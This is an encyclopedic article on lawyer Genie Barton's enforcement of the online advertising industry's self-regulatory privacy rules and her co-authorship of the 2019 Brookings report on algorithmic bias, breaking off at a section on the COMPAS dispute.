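# Genie Barton: advertising self-regulation and the 2019 Brookings report on algorithmic bias

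## Barton's legal career and the advertising industry's privacy rules, to 2011

Genie Barton is an American lawyer who directed the program that enforced the online advertising industry's privacy rules. For years her job was to hold companies to rules that their own trade associations had written, an arrangement called self-regulation. In May 2019 she co-wrote, with Nicol Turner Lee and Paul Resnick, a widely read Brookings Institution report on algorithmic bias, meaning outcomes that are systematically less favorable to one group when no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. The report likewise asks companies that use algorithms to examine themselves.

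### Government and telecoms law

Most of what is on record about Barton's early career comes from three short speaker biographies, none of which gives dates for her jobs. The fullest is *Genie Barton*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). She studied at Oxford and at George Washington University's law school, graduating summa cum laude, and began as a clerk at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of the challenges to government agencies' decisions. She was a legislative counsel at the Department of Commerce, where she represented its telecommunications, standards and patent agencies.

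She was also Solicitor to the Board of the Congressional Office of Compliance, a small agency that handles disputes under the Congressional Accountability Act, which applied federal workplace laws to Congress. The Act became law on January 23, 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Compliance* (2017), so Barton cannot have held the post before then. Congressional leaders choose the office's five-member board. The office enforced rules against the institution that had set it up, and Barton later did similar work for advertisers.

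Barton held senior posts in the Federal Communications Commission's wireless bureau and general counsel's office. *Genie Barton*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists fifteen years of government service in all. She then became vice president and general counsel of USTelecom, the trade association for broadband companies, where she worked on privacy, online advertising, network management and the legal classification of broadband.

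Barton next worked for the Council of Better Business Bureaus (CBBB), the national body of the Better Business Bureau system. An undated trade report, RBR's *BBB beefs up Advertising Accountability Program*, says the CBBB chose "Eugenie Barton", who had recently worked at USTelecom, to direct its new Accountability Program. She was in the job by November 8, 2011, when BBB National Programs' *Accountability Program Achieves Voluntary Compliance With Online Behavioral Advertising Self-Regulation* (2011) quoted her as director.

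### Following a browser from site to site

The program policed interest-based advertising, also called online behavioral advertising, which is chosen for a person using data on what they did across unrelated websites or apps. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, gave an example in *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009). Someone searches a travel site for flights to New York but buys nothing. Later, the person visits a local newspaper's site to read about the Washington Nationals baseball team and sees an airline's advertisement for flights from Washington to New York.

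The travel site and the newspaper do not need to deal with each other, because both belong to one advertising company's network, which may include hundreds or thousands of sites. While the person was looking at flights, the company placed a cookie, a small text file, in their browser. It linked the cookie to a record of the pages the person had visited, the advertisements they had seen and how often they had seen each one. When the person opened the newspaper's site, the company recognized the cookie, inferred an interest in New York and showed the matching advertisement. It could also combine the two visits and choose an advertisement that mentions the New York Yankees.

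The company never needs to know the person's name. Advertisers had long relied on this, but FTC staff thought the line between identifiable and anonymous data was blurring, and wanted protection for any data that could reasonably be associated with a particular consumer, computer or device. They worried that people could not see their data being collected, that companies could build detailed profiles, and that data on health, money or children might reach the wrong people or be used for unforeseen purposes. They weighed these concerns against the free content that advertising pays for and the personalization that many consumers seemed to like.

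Before asking the industry to write its own rules, the FTC had recommended in 2000 that Congress pass an online privacy law, but no general law followed. By December 2007 its staff were proposing principles for companies to adopt themselves. They wanted "more meaningful and enforceable self-regulation" (FTC, 2007) that kept competition vigorous and left room for many business models. They also feared that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation in a quickly changing market.

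The proposal drew sixty-three comments from eighty-seven companies, advocates, academics and others. The revised version of February 2009 had four parts: clear notice and a choice about collection; reasonable security and limited retention; express consent before a company applied a changed policy to data it already held; and express consent for using sensitive data. Staff narrowed the scope by excluding a website's use of data on its own visitors and contextual advertising, which depends only on the current page or search.

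In the FTC's announcement of the report, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned that this "could be the last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked before Congress and the agency stepped in. His colleague Pamela Jones Harbour thought the staff had focused too narrowly on advertising, when the problem was data collection in general, both online and offline.

### The 2009 Principles

The industry responded on July 2, 2009, with its own Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising, the first of what became the DAA Principles. *Advertising Industry Publishes Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Data Collection* (Driscoll, Glist and Small, 2009) listed the drafters as the CBBB and four trade associations, for advertising agencies, national advertisers, direct marketers and interactive media. That day, Jon Leibowitz, by then FTC chairman, welcomed the principles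 as "a direct response" to the agency and to consumer groups, though the FTC was still reviewing the details (*Statement of Chairman Jon Leibowitz on the Trade Associations’ Privacy Principles*, 2009).

The IAB's *Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) sets out seven principles: education, transparency, consumer control, data security, material changes, sensitive data and accountability. It defines online behavioral advertising as collecting data about web viewing from a particular computer or device, over time and across unaffiliated sites, to predict the user's interests and deliver matching advertising. It excludes contextual advertising and a site's use of its own visitors' data, as the FTC staff did, and also excludes data collected for any purpose other than behavioral advertising. It agrees with the staff that users have a right to choose whether or not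 the company knows their names.

The main new feature was enhanced notice, a link separate from the privacy policy that tells users about the data collection and leads to an opt-out. An advertising network could put the link in or around the advertisement, or elsewhere on the page by arrangement with the site. Otherwise, it could be listed, usually on an industry website, and rely on the site owner to link to that list. A site did not have to add its own link if its advertisements already carried the notice. If a site linked to the industry list but a network tracking its visitors had failed to join it, only the network was in breach.

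Most companies had to offer users an opt-out, which meant they could track a user until the user objected. The rules were stricter for "service providers", companies such as internet access providers and makers of browser toolbars that can see all or nearly all of the addresses a person visits. These companies had to obtain consent first, offer an easy way to withdraw it, and strip or scramble identifying details in the data. Barton had represented broadband companies at USTelecom, so she had spoken for firms under the strictest rules before she began enforcing the rules on all companies. Her biographies do not mention what position, if any, she had taken on the consent requirement.

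FTC staff had traditionally counted financial information, health information, information about children and Social Security numbers as sensitive. The industry's 2009 text kept the protection for children under 13, but for adults it required consent only for financial account numbers, Social Security numbers, prescriptions and medical records about a specific individual. On a plain reading, a company could still infer an illness from the articles someone read and advertise accordingly, unless that person opted out. The drafters conceded that the list might need to grow.

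Except where children were concerned, none of the seven principles limited an advertiser's freedom to choose who would see an offer. The principles dealt with what people knew about the tracking and whether they could stop it. The industry later added a second code, the Multi-Site Data Principles, which forbade companies to use advertising data to decide whether someone got insurance or a job. That ban is the closest the advertising rules came to the subject of the 2019 report, because it addresses harmful decisions about people rather than the tracking itself.

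### Who enforced what

The trade associations that wrote the rules formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) to administer them. Scott Meyer, whose firm Better Advertising worked on the scheme, told AdExchanger that the DAA also owned the small icon that marked interest-based advertisements and licensed it to companies. The National Advertising Review Council, an alliance between the CBBB and the advertising industry, set the policies and procedures for enforcement. The CBBB ran the Accountability Program and hired Evidon to supply the monitoring technology. The Direct Marketing Association had a parallel role and wrote the Principles into the ethics code that bound its members.

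The self-regulatory program took longer to set up than its founders had planned. The 2009 text set a goal of having enforcement in place by the beginning of 2010. When the associations launched the icon on October 4, 2010, they said in the IAB's *View the Self-Regulatory Program for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2010) that monitoring and enforcement would start in 2011.

The CBBB had no statutory power over the companies it investigated. It could publish its findings, and it could refer a company that refused to cooperate or to correct a violation to the FTC, which then decided whether to investigate under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Referrals had more force because the Principles required companies to state in their privacy notices that they adhered to the rules. FTC staff had already warned that a company must keep its promises about data, so a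 firm that announced its adherence and then ignored the rules could be charged with deception. The FTC would have needed another ground to act against a firm that had never made the promise.

The CBBB's independence in judging compliance with the Principles was open to question because it had been involved in developing them. In the National Advertising Review Council's *Multistakeholder Process to Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct* (2012), a comment to the Department of Commerce, Barton and her superior Lee Peeler called neutral third-party administration essential to credible self-regulation. They also wrote that the drafting of the Principles had been confidential and that the CBBB had taken part. Mastria, the DAA's managing director, described the CBBB's role to a Senate committee as consultation.

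Barton and Peeler defended the arrangement by arguing that nobody can enforce an industry code unless the industry has agreed to it, and that people who know the business write rules that work technically. The point about compliance is fair, but needing the industry's agreement also meant that the rules could be no stricter than the participating companies would accept, and even a neutral enforcer could not fix that afterward.

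### The antitrust question

Before the program published any decisions, the CBBB asked the FTC's competition staff whether the program might violate antitrust law. An agreement among competitors on how to do business, with punishment for those who do otherwise, raises antitrust concerns because it can shut a rival out of the market. Advertising networks that jointly enforced a privacy standard might, for instance, use it against a newcomer with a different business model.

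Staff of the Bureau of Competition replied in an advisory opinion letter that they had "no present intention to challenge" the program. Reed Smith (2011), a law firm writing for its clients, and Law360's *Holding Online Behavioral Ad Cos. Accountable* (2011) both date the letter to August 15, 2011. The staff acknowledged that companies would be conforming to a common standard, but reasoned that a standard about information and choice would probably give consumers more control without reducing the range of competing goods and services. According to the FTC's summary of the letter, they saw "little or no potential for competitive harm".

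Staff reached that conclusion partly because they judged the scheme's burdens relatively minor, although companies paid fees to use the icon and the DAA's opt-out page. A company that would not correct a violation faced a public report, referral to the FTC and possibly the loss of its trade association membership, sanctions that did not appear unreasonable to staff. They wrote, however, that a pact among competitors to deny advertising space to companies outside the rules would be "troubling".

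The program did not stop companies from using other tools, such as a "do not track" setting in the browser, which would let a person refuse tracking once instead of opting out through the industry's own links. Staff said they might reconsider if the industry's joint enforcement later got in the way of protections that were as good or better.

The FTC staff's letter answered only the competition question and expressly left aside whether the privacy Principles were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Competition Bureau Approves Privacy Self-Regulatory Program* said that the competition lawyers were not speaking for their consumer-protection colleagues. In its most recent assessment of adequacy, a December 2010 report that Reed Smith quoted to its clients, the FTC had called the industry's efforts on privacy "too slow" and found that they had so far failed to provide adequate protection.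 Barton's program began testing companies' opt-outs in the same month that the competition staff sent their letter.

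## Enforcing the advertising privacy rules, 2011 to 2018

### How a case worked

The Accountability Program found cases through its own monitoring and through complaints. When staff saw a likely breach, they could write to ask the company to show that it was following the DAA Principles. BBB National Programs' *DAAP Decisions and Guidance* describes the later steps. If the company's reply left staff with doubts, they opened a formal review. They then published a decision that named the company, described the problem and the company's response, and explained the rule to the rest of the industry. A company that was already fixing the fault when the review began got a shorter public notice. Staff could also close a case, usually publishing the reason but withholding the company's name.

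A March 2018 case began with a consumer's complaint that Liftopia, a website that sold ski-resort tickets, gave visitors no up-front notice of tracking. According to BBB National Programs' *Website Elevates Privacy Notice* (2018), staff found that Liftopia had written a strong description of the tracking and linked to the industry's opt-out pages, but only in its privacy policy. The rules let a website rely on the notices in its advertisements. But other companies collected data on some Liftopia pages that showed no interest-based advertisements, so visitors to those pages got no up-front notice of the collection.

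Liftopia settled the matter by adding a "Your Ad Choices" link to the footer of its site. The link was separate from the one to the privacy policy and led straight to the section on advertising. Barton said she was glad the company had acted quickly, and called the buried disclosure "the very problem that enhanced notice exists to remedy". Liftopia did not have to collect less data or allow fewer trackers, and the new link helped only visitors who scrolled to the footer.

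SunTrust, a bank, repeatedly refused to take part in the program, saying that federal and state examinations already took up all the resources it had for such work. In May 2014 the program publicly announced the refusal and referred the bank to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, which was not obliged to act on the referral. It was the program's first referral to any government agency. By the program's own count, companies had complied in all 32 of its earlier formal inquiries (BBB National Programs, *SunTrust Bank Referred to the CFPB for Refusal to Participate in Self-Regulation*, 2014). Bracy's *With CFPB Referral, Is OBA Self-Regulation Growing Teeth?* reported that the bureau could not yet comment.

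### Companies that had never signed up

Barton told MediaPost that her program covered everyone who used behavioral targeting and did not depend on voluntary membership. In *Accountability Program Issues Six Decisions on OBA Practices*, the lawyers Mon and Rosenfeld likewise advised clients that any company doing this kind of advertising could face an inquiry, whether or not it had pledged to follow the rules. The law firm ZwillGen wrote in *What the Newest DAA “Compliance Warning” and its Enforcement Means* (2014) that the program's reach extended across the industry "at least, by its own fiat".

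There were practical reasons to cover companies that were not members. Users cannot tell which of the companies tracking them belong to which trade association, so an opt-out that only members honored would have been of little use. The program could also use its two sanctions, publishing a decision and writing to a regulator, without a company's consent.

It was harder for the FTC to charge an outsider with deception, because an outsider had not promised to follow the rules. But ZwillGen pointed out that the program also criticized companies for not posting a statement of compliance on their websites. An outsider that posted one in response was making that promise for the first time, and the FTC could then hold the company to it.

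### The first decisions and the ban on eligibility uses

The six decisions of November 8, 2011, all concerned opt-outs. An opt-out was usually a cookie that signaled an advertising company not to track the browser. When the cookie expired, the company could start again without asking. The industry standard was therefore a minimum of five years, but four of the six companies' opt-outs expired much sooner. PredictAd's lasted a month, Reedge's a year, and those of Martini Media and Forbes Media Extension less than six months. At Forbes Media Extension, opting out through Internet Explorer also took three or four minutes.

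The other two companies had opt-outs that people could not reach or use. Staff tested QuinStreet's buttons in five browsers and found them missing or broken in four. Veruta told the program that it had lost the link to its opt-out during a software upgrade. All six companies agreed to make corrections, most of which only involved changing a date or restoring a link. In a 2012 case, Facilitate Digital Holdings agreed to meet the five-year standard, but 4As' *Self-Regulation Keeps Pace With Innovation* noted that the company "has not yet done so".

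At about the same time, the DAA issued its Multi-Site Data Principles, which extended the rules from advertising to almost any use of data about a person's browsing across unrelated websites. Companies now had to offer notice and a choice for these other uses too, with exceptions for running and securing their systems, for market research and product development, and for data that they would soon strip of identifying details. The principles banned some uses whatever the user had chosen. Hunton's *New Self-Regulatory Principles for Multi-Site Data* lists these as deciding whether someone is eligible for employment, credit, health care treatment or insurance, and Inside Privacy's *DAA Releases Self-Regulatory Principles for Multi-Site Data* adds insurance underwriting and pricing.

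Stu Ingis, the DAA's general counsel, gave the reason in remarks that his law firm, Venable (2011), reposted. Policymakers had asked the industry to cover all collection and use of data, and privacy advocates feared that online data might help decide who got a job or health insurance. Barton's IAPP biography lists the ban on using advertising data for "entitlement decisions" among the rules her program enforced.

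The Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Mobile Guidance*, the version for phones, has the most detailed wording. On employment, it prohibits using the data to determine "adverse terms and conditions of or ineligibility for" a job, a promotion or continued employment. A company that passes data on does not break the rule if it had a reasonable basis for believing that the recipient would not misuse it. The list of prohibited uses does not include housing or, on a plain reading, choosing who sees an advertisement for a job or a loan. An advertising company could therefore use someone's browsing history to prevent them from seeing a vacancy, even though an employer could not use it to reject their application.

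The ban was also hard to enforce with the program's methods. Staff could load a web page and check for the right link, but they could not see whether an insurer consulted browsing data when setting a premium. Customers could not see this either, so they had no reason to complain. Looking back later on the program's first 100 public actions, its head named enhanced notice, precise location and children's privacy as the main themes, and did not mention eligibility.

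### Publishers, cookie-less tracking and apps

In 2013 the program turned to website owners. Many companies that were careful to put the icon on their own advertisements let others collect data on their websites without notice. The program warned them that they could rely on the notices inside advertisements only if an advertisement with such a notice appeared on every page where others collected data, and led to an opt-out for all the companies involved. Otherwise they needed their own link. BMW and the broker Scottrade had already added one after formal reviews. The program could send enforcement letters based on the warning starting January 1, 2014.

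The first decisions under the warning came on October 28, 2014, and involved Best Buy, Yelp, BuzzFeed, Answers Corporation and Go.com, which were much better known than the advertising networks of 2011. All five agreed to add the notice, which, according to JD Supra, generally carried a label such as "AdChoices" or "About our ads". Etsy, Imgur and two other sites followed in May 2015.

The program was equally strict with companies that supplied advertising technology. MediaMath ran a platform on which advertisers managed their own campaigns, and it had contracts and other precautions meant to make them display the icon. The program still found MediaMath in breach, reasoning that firms with such sophisticated tools "cannot be merely passive suppliers".

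Meanwhile, cookies were becoming less useful for tracking. A cookie in one browser reveals nothing about what the same person does in another browser or inside a phone app. Companies could link a person's devices by asking the person to log in on each one, or they could infer the link. The FTC (2015) described how companies inferred it by combining details such as a device's type, operating system, fonts and internet address into a digital fingerprint. Consumers generally could not see this happening and, unlike with cookies, could not control it.

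In a compliance warning in August 2014, the program said that it would enforce the Principles whatever technology a company used, rejecting the view of some in the industry that existing rules could not deal with the new techniques. *BBB Accountability Program Issues Warning to Online Interest-Based Advertisers* (2014) traces the program's argument to a 2012 decision on BlueCava, a company that identified devices without cookies. The program had asked BlueCava to tell users that its opt-out worked only on the device where they chose it, and to develop one that would work across devices.

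The program next turned to apps, and on May 4, 2016, it published decisions on popular ones from Spinrilla, Top Free Games and Bearbit Studios under the headline "New Cop on the Mobile Privacy Beat", according to BBB National Programs' *Decision Summaries*. In July it reported flaws in the privacy notices of other popular apps. The mobile rules were stricter than the web rules only on precise location. An app's publisher had to get consent before passing a user's location to an advertising company and provide an easy way to withdraw it. The advertising company could either ask the user for consent itself or obtain "reasonable assurances" that the publisher had gotten it. A contract in which the publisher promised to get consent was enough, so the advertising company did not necessarily have to check that the publisher had asked users.

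### Barton at the FTC workshop

When people doubted that advertisers could police themselves, Barton usually answered that an independent third party did it instead. She told Marketing Dive that the industry had called in that third party and that "we're backstopped by regulatory authority". She also said that 28% of people recognized and understood the blue icon, more than knew who their member of Congress was. By that figure, nearly three-quarters of people did not know what the icon was for.

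The FTC examined the industry's case at a public workshop on cross-device tracking on November 16, 2015. Its staff had looked at 20 popular websites beforehand and had trouble telling when such tracking was happening. Barton sat on the policy panel with Leigh Freund of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an industry association, and three people from outside the advertising trade: Jason Kint, who represented online publishers; Laura Moy of New America's Open Technology Institute; and Joseph Turow, a communication professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

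The DAA's guidance on the subject, released the same day, provided for an opt-out on each device. Barton said that a device on which someone had opted out became a "black hole", with no data for interest-based advertising leaving it and no such advertisements coming in. According to AdExchanger's *The FTC Seeks Clarity On Cross-Device Tracking*, she thought that a universal opt-out, covering all of a person's devices, was the way forward, but that the industry was "not there yet". Her program had asked BlueCava for something like it three years earlier. The trade associations' guidance required less, and she had to enforce it.

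The opt-out did not fully cover even a single device. Advertising companies link devices in a "graph," a record of which phones, tablets and computers probably belong to the same person. The Digital Advertising Alliance's *Application of the Self-Regulatory Principles of Transparency and Control to Data* (2015) states in a footnote that the opt-out "does not address choice with regard to the creation of a 'graph.'" After a person opted out on a phone, a company could therefore keep recording that the phone probably belonged to that person.

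Ingis said that companies also used graphs for security and fraud prevention, and that the DAA did not want to weaken those protections. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rules, which already exempted security and fraud prevention from the opt-out. The DAA could have allowed graphs for those purposes and let people refuse other uses.

Barton also said that "people don't necessarily want to opt out" and that they want to feel they understand what is going on and have some control over it. Turow's research supports part of this. He found that 58% of American internet users agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers knew about them and that they had come to accept having little, which he interpreted as resignation. He also said that people who knew more about online tracking tended to be more resigned, which is a problem for a program that relied on telling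 people about it.

His other findings fit Barton's view better. IAPP's *FTC Eyes Cross-Device Tracking, Issues Warning* reports that between 55 and 60% of consumers thought a company with a privacy policy on its website did not share their data. People who believe that have little reason to open the policy, so Barton had grounds for wanting the notice elsewhere.

Moy raised an objection that better links do not answer. If the experts in the room struggled to understand cross-device tracking, she said, most consumers had no chance of understanding it, but not knowing its extent did not mean they didn't care. She added that opting in or out meant less and less as companies became better at combining and analyzing data. Kint also challenged the economic argument. He said behavioral advertising brought his members only a low single-digit percentage of their advertising revenue, so it could not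 be what paid for everything on the web.

### What the numbers show

According to Barton's biography for the workshop, the program had published 58 inquiries, advised hundreds of companies, answered more than 12,000 complaints and reviewed more than 30,000 websites. By April 2, 2019, it had taken 100 public actions. Jon Brescia, formerly its director of adjudications and technology, was running it by then. More than half of the cases involved enhanced notice, and the "vast majority" of companies made the changes the program recommended, according to BBB National Programs' *First 100 Actions* (2019).

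These are the program's own counts. Dividing the 58 inquiries by the 30,000 websites would not give a rate of violation, because staff chose which problems to pursue formally and dealt with others in private, and many of the 58 cases involved advertising networks. The compliance record covers only companies that had already received a letter, a small and unusual group.

Missing notices appear to have remained common. In March 2018, more than four years after it began enforcing the notice rule against publishers, the program conceded that there was "still much work to be done" with them. Its 99th and 100th public actions, on the genealogy company MyHeritage and the clothing company Mizzen and Main, were again about missing notices. The program could evidently get a company to fix its website after contacting it, but it is unknown whether this changed the behavior of companies it never contacted.

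In a speech that Next TV's *Brill* reported, Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, had said that the FTC would look at how robust the enforcement was and also at whether consumers understood the controls and could use them easily. Otherwise, she said, "the program simply won't be effective". The program had a respectable enforcement record for a small office without legal powers. Its record on consumer understanding was poor, judging by the best available figure, Barton's own 28%.

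### The program in 2026

The program continues as the Digital Advertising Accountability Program of BBB National Programs and now also enforces the DAA's rules on political advertising. Its website lists twelve formal decisions for 2019 but only three for 2025. A March 2026 decision concerned Audiomob, a London company that places audio advertisements in mobile games. Players who clicked "Report Ad" could complain that an advertisement was repetitive or irrelevant but found no clear way to opt out. In a remedy similar to Best Buy's in 2014, Audiomob added an "AdChoices" link and a statement that it adheres to the DAA Principles, according to BBB National Programs' *Privacy Watchdog Ensures Audiomob Adheres to Digital Advertising Privacy Best Practices* (2026).

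That same month FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told an advertising conference in New York that there would always be a place for self-regulation, including where privacy laws exist. AdExchanger's *Hot Takes From FTC Commissioner Mark Meador On Cookies* reports his view that a neutral third party must run it, with industry support and enough authority to act on complaints, including by sending cases to the FTC. Barton had defended her program in much the same terms. But the model Meador praised was another BBB unit, the National Advertising Division, which checks whether advertisements are truthful and regularly refers companies to the FTC.

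Meador, an antitrust lawyer, also warned that large companies could use self-regulation as a pretext to keep out a new competitor, a risk that FTC staff had considered before Barton's first cases. Asked whether cookie-based opt-outs give people meaningful control, he said "it depends" on how well they work in practice compared with the alternatives. The NAI had already discontinued its cookie-based opt-out tool in September 2025. Alan Chapell, the privacy lawyer interviewing Meador, pointed out that people frequently delete their cookies. Doing so also deletes an opt-out cookie, even one set to last five years.

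## How the 2019 Brookings report was made and how it explains bias

### Barton's route to the report

In March 2018 Barton was still speaking for the Accountability Program. By May 22, 2019, when Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, she had left the program, and it is not clear where she had gone. The first footnote lists her as president of the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust and a member of the IAPP's research advisory board. In the same note the authors thank "the current leadership" of that institute for its input, which is odd if its president was one of them. The appendix lists her under "Privacy Genie" without explanation. Brookings's article about the launch mentions only her IAPP role.

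Barton most likely moved from the program to the institute, left the institute before publication, and then worked for herself as Privacy Genie, but none of this is certain. The "current leadership" could be colleagues who served alongside her. If the appendix shows where people worked when the authors consulted them, Privacy Genie may have come before the presidency. Her IAPP profile does not help, because it is undated and still lists her at the CBBB.

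Algorithms are an unusual subject for BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust. According to its *2018 Annual Report*, the institute spent about $1.2 million that year, and its programs included a tool for reporting scams and financial education for military families. Its stated methods include bringing experts together to set guidelines, which would fit the meetings behind the Brookings report. But the annual report contains no mention of such meetings or of Barton.

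Her co-authors' backgrounds were more obviously relevant to the report. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist and a fellow at Brookings's Center for Technology Innovation, had published a 2018 paper on racial bias in algorithms and joined an ITIF (2018) panel on algorithmic accountability. Paul Resnick was a professor of information at the University of Michigan.

No published account explains how Barton came to join them or which passages she wrote. Given her career, she may have written the advice on self-regulation, but this is an inference, and Turner Lee was interested in the subject too. At a panel discussion that October, recorded in Brookings' *Ways to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Problems* (2019), with Barton in the audience, Turner Lee suggested a label for AI software like the Energy Star label on appliances. She hoped it would bring about "some level of self-regulatory behavior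 from companies".

### The roundtables, the money and the launch

The three authors drew on two roundtables. They don't give dates for the meetings, only that they took place around the adoption of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This probably means 2018, when the law took effect. The appendix lists 40 participants, including the authors and three other people from Brookings. The other 34 came from universities, companies, advocacy groups and a congressional office.

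Two of the outsiders had links to Barton's old job. Julie Brill, by then at Microsoft, had warned as an FTC commissioner that the advertising program would fail if consumers could not use its controls. The "John Brescia" listed for the Better Business Bureau is presumably Jon Brescia, who took over Barton's program.

The authors quote many participants by name, but they say in a footnote that the recommendations are their own and do not represent a consensus. The participants disagreed, for instance, about whether a model should use data that stands in for race or sex.

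Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave Brookings general, unrestricted support, and Resnick was a consultant to Facebook. Brookings discloses both facts and states that donations did not influence the findings and that Resnick's work was independent. Eight of the 40 participants worked for Facebook, Google or Microsoft. The report does criticize donors, and its examples of bias include an Amazon hiring tool, Facebook's housing advertisements and facial-analysis software that IBM and Microsoft promised to improve. It is harder to rule out an influence on the remedies, several of which rely on companies to examine themselves.

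The launch took place at Brookings on the afternoon of publication. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, gave the keynote and called algorithms "opinions embedded in math". Darrell West, who directed the Center for Technology Innovation, then moderated a panel of the three authors. Brookings's article summarizes the discussion but doesn't attribute any remark to Barton. *New research on best practices and policies to reduce consumer harms* (2019), a notice from the Center for Social Media Responsibility at Resnick's university, links to a video of the panel.

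### What counts as bias, and where it comes from

The authors focus on computer models that make inferences about people, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan. Such a model learns from training data, a set of past cases with known outcomes, and applies the patterns it finds to new people. The authors count a worse outcome for one group as bias only if no relevant difference between the groups justifies it.

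This definition depends on which differences between groups count as relevant. A lender that turns down more applicants from one group is not biased under it if those applicants are less likely to repay and that is a fair basis for the decision. Someone has to judge whether it is fair. American courts have long faced the same question in cases of disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), which the report cites, an employer lost because it chose workers using intelligence tests and a high school diploma requirement, which favored white applicants and had no connection to the jobs.

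The report's definition of bias covers both disparate impact and deliberate unequal treatment, and it includes groups that federal law does not protect. The report gives the example of a college admissions officer who worries that an algorithm is screening out rural or low-income applicants. At the October panel, Turner Lee said that some discrimination always occurs online and that much of it only reflects taste, such as her own liking for blue dresses. She worried about the remaining fifth or so of cases, in areas such as criminal justice, employment, financial services and health care.

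Bias can enter at any stage of a project, including the choice of what to predict. Brookings (2023) summarized this point in a slide, credited to the 2019 report, with separate columns for design, training data and results. The report itself focuses on two causes, both involving the data.

The first cause of bias is historical prejudice. Amazon built a recruiting tool from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark down any résumé containing the word "women's". Amazon removed the terms it had found, but could not rule out other ways the tool might favor men, and abandoned it. Prejudice can also reinforce itself. If an advertising system mostly shows high-interest credit cards to black users, some of them will click, and the system will count the clicks as evidence that they want those cards. It may never collect evidence that they would have preferred a cheaper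 card, because it never showed them one.

The other cause is data that represents some groups badly. The MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial facial-analysis products. They identified white men as male 99% of the time, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was over 20% in one product and 34% in the other two. The authors attribute this largely to a shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data. Too many records of a group can also do harm. Black Americans are over-represented in the mug-shot databases that police search with facial recognition, so they are more likely to be falsely matched.

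The two causes need different remedies, which the authors could have made clearer. Collecting more faces should make a facial-analysis product fairer and more accurate, but another ten years of résumés from the same company would only have strengthened the same preference in Amazon's tool.

### Why leaving out race or sex may not help

Keeping race and sex out of the data often fails to prevent bias because of proxies, data points that stand in for a protected trait. American neighborhoods are so segregated that a person's zip code is a good clue to their race. Amazon decided where to offer same-day delivery based on how many Prime members lived in a zip code, whether there was a warehouse nearby, and whether enough people would deliver there. It did not consider race, but it still left out poor, mostly black neighborhoods.

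Advertising has the same problem. Facebook let housing advertisers choose their audience by zip code and other details. The advertising industry's ban on using data to decide people's eligibility did not cover housing.

Leaving out a trait can hurt the group that the omission is meant to protect. The report cites research by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who found that women in many places reoffend less often than men with similar records. If a risk tool must ignore sex, it gives a woman the same score as a man with the same record, which overstates her risk. Judges who rely on the score may keep her in jail when they would release a man who was just as likely to reoffend.

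A company that does not know which groups people belong to cannot easily check whether it treats those groups differently. The 2019 report warns that privacy laws could stop companies from finding bias, and it proposes a legal safe harbor for companies that use sensitive data for that purpose. This conflicts with the usual approach to privacy regulation, a field in which Barton had worked for years. FTC staff and the advertising industry had both treated limits on sensitive data as a protection for consumers. Barton was well placed to see the conflict, but nothing shows that she was the one who raised it.

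### Sweeney's study of arrest-record advertisements

The example closest to Barton's field is a study by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher who later became the FTC's chief technologist. Sweeney had noticed that a search for her name brought up advertisements suggesting she had been arrested, though she had no arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records about people. Some of its advertisements had headlines such as "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", while others only offered information.

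To test whether race made a difference, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, began with 63 first names given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies, nearly all taken from earlier research on birth records. She then collected the full names of 2,184 real people with those first names and checked photographs where she could find them. The names were good guides to race, since 88% of the pictures for black-identifying names showed black people and 96% of those for white-identifying names showed white people. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google.

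| Instant Checkmate advertisements | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting an arrest, Reuters.com | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Suggesting an arrest, Google.com | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. On Reuters.com, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below one in a thousand. Sweeney also applied a test that federal regulators use in employment cases, under which a practice is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. With a neutral advertisement counted as success, the rate for black-identifying names was 77% of the rate for white-identifying names on Reuters.com and 40% on Google.com.

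The percentages for Google.com understate the difference because they leave out searches that brought up no Instant Checkmate advertisement. Google.com displayed 366 of the company's advertisements for black-identifying names and only 66 for white-identifying names, even though Sweeney's sample had 835 black-identifying names and 1,349 white-identifying ones.

It is less clear who was responsible. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. An advertiser could supply several versions of an advertisement, and paid only when someone clicked. If Google's system more often showed the versions that attracted more clicks, and people were more likely to click on "Arrested?" beside a black-sounding name, the pattern could have developed without anyone at either company choosing it. Sweeney raised the possibility that the technology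 was exposing society's bias, but her searches could not show what caused the pattern. She recorded every company's advertisements, but only Instant Checkmate's used the word "arrest", and the searches lasted about a month, more than six years before the Brookings report.

Barton's program could not have acted against these advertisements, because a company could have shown them without breaking any rule the program enforced. Sweeney cleared her browser's cookies before every search, so the advertisements did not depend on her earlier browsing. Google matched them to the name in the search box, which made them contextual advertising, and the DAA Principles did not cover that. The ban on eligibility uses did not apply either, because nobody was deciding whether to give someone a job or a loan.

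Jinyan Zang, who worked with Sweeney on a later study of credit card advertisements, took part in the roundtables, and the Brookings authors thank him in their first footnote.

### The COMPAS dispute

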